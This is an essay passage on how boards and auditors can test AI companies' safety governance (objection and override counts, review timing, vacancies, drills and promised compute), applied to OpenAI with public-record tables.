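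The number of times a safety officer was overridden is of little use without the number of times the officer objected. An officer who objected six times and was overridden every time has no influence. If none of the six objections was overridden, the officer either has real power or objects only to small things. If the officer never objected, the board has to work out whether there was anything to object to.

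Suppose one release in ten has a problem that a competent officer would challenge. The chance that ten releases in a row contain no such problem is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the director can learn little from ten approvals without a challenge. After 30 releases the chance falls to 4%, but at one major release every 110 days, an estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite, that would take nine years. The director could learn more quickly by reading the files on three approvals in which a tester had recorded a doubt, and asking the officer what result would have led to a refusal. An officer who can't name one probably wasn't going to refuse.

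For the third test, the gap between the last result and the signatures should be measured in hours rather than days. If the last biology result arrives at six on Wednesday evening and both signatures are in by nine, nobody has read a 200-page report carefully. A company can defend a short gap if the decision-makers had followed the results for weeks and only one small test was outstanding. The auditor also needs to confirm that the tests covered the version of the model that customers got.

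Vacancies are easy to count, but their effect is hard to judge without knowing who held the post's powers in the meantime. Three months without a head of safety may do no harm if a named deputy has the same powers and uses them. A vacancy is worrying if releases continued and nobody can say who had the authority to stop them. Companies can also end a vacancy on paper by abolishing the post, so records should show when someone held the duties as well as when someone held the title.

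NVIDIA's framework is unusual in promising regular safety drills. A realistic drill might start at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, when an outside researcher sends in a working method for getting past the biology filter. The auditor records how long the message takes to reach somebody who can restrict the model, and whether that person does so. A drill can also test the approval process. With the committee chair's agreement, the auditor could put an invented but serious doubt into the file for a practice release and see whether it reaches the chief executive. Once a year is probably enough, because a company that does this often will teach staff to treat real doubts as exercises.

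### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team shows why the resource test needs monthly figures. In July 2023, the company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team over the next four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to that share and that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

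The promise was also vague. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and its capacity then tripled every year (both numbers are invented). Three readings of "20%" give very different amounts:

| Year starting in July | Total capacity | 20% of each year's capacity | 20% of the 2023 capacity, every year | 20% of the 2023 capacity, spread over four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
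| 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 2024 | 300 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| 2025 | 900 | 180 | 20 | 5 |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 540 | 20 | 5 |

The wording of the company's promise fits the last two columns better than the third, which is how people often present it. Under either of the last two, the team's share of the total would have fallen below 1% by the fourth year. The public promise also included no interim date, so if the team had complained after ten months, the company could have answered that it still had more than three years to deliver.

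A board could have prevented this with a one-page document that stated the promise in chip-hours per quarter and named the executive responsible for delivering them. Each month, the team's leaders would have reported how many they had requested and received. The directors would have seen a shortfall in the first quarter, while both leaders were still at the company. It is unclear whether OpenAI's directors ever received figures like these.

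A company can report misleadingly good figures for the chips it gives its safety team by counting ordinary product testing as safety work, or by delivering the chips at times when nobody else wants them. The safety team should confirm the figures itself, and the auditor should ask which experiments the team gave up on because it didn't expect to get the chips.

### Applying the tests to OpenAI

OpenAI is a good subject because the press has covered it so closely. Companies with less coverage would have more blanks in the middle column:

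| Test | What is public | What an outsider can't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases delayed or changed | It paused about two weeks of training after the Hugging Face break-in, and slowed its next model in August 2026 over its cyber abilities | Who asked for either step, and whether the Safety Advisory Group has ever held back an ordinary release |
| Overrides | Leadership can reject the group's advice, and the board can reverse leadership | How often either has happened; the chair of the board's safety committee has declined to say whether it ever used its powers |
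| Time with the final results | Outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, as the Future of Life Institute found | The dates of the last results and signatures for any model |
| Vacant posts | The head of Preparedness post was empty for about ten months before February 2026; no successor announced since July | Who held the authority in between, and whether the separate risk owners have all of it now |
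| Promised resources | The Superalignment team reportedly never got its share; new monitoring takes about 20% more computing power on some training runs | What today's safety teams request and receive |
| Drills | None published | Whether OpenAI holds any |

OpenAI's slowdown of a model in August is the strongest public evidence that its arrangement changed a decision, because a threshold in the company's own framework triggered the slowdown. But it came a few weeks after an embarrassing break-in, when almost any management would have been careful. A similar decision made without a recent incident would be more convincing.

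The break-in was also an unplanned drill, and it went poorly because the warning in May didn't lead to an adequate response before July. A planned drill that sent a similar warning up the same route might have found the problem with much less harm.

OpenAI does badly on vacancies, at least on the public record. It could answer this criticism by publishing the date each risk owner took over and what that person has the authority to stop.

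Judging OpenAI on the other tests requires records that only its directors, its auditors and perhaps a regulator can get. The most useful records to request would be the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations on the last ten releases, along with leadership's decision and reasons for each. Some recommendations may be no more than "proceed", and a few overrides with good reasons shouldn't cause alarm. It would be much more serious if the group had made no recommendation on a release.
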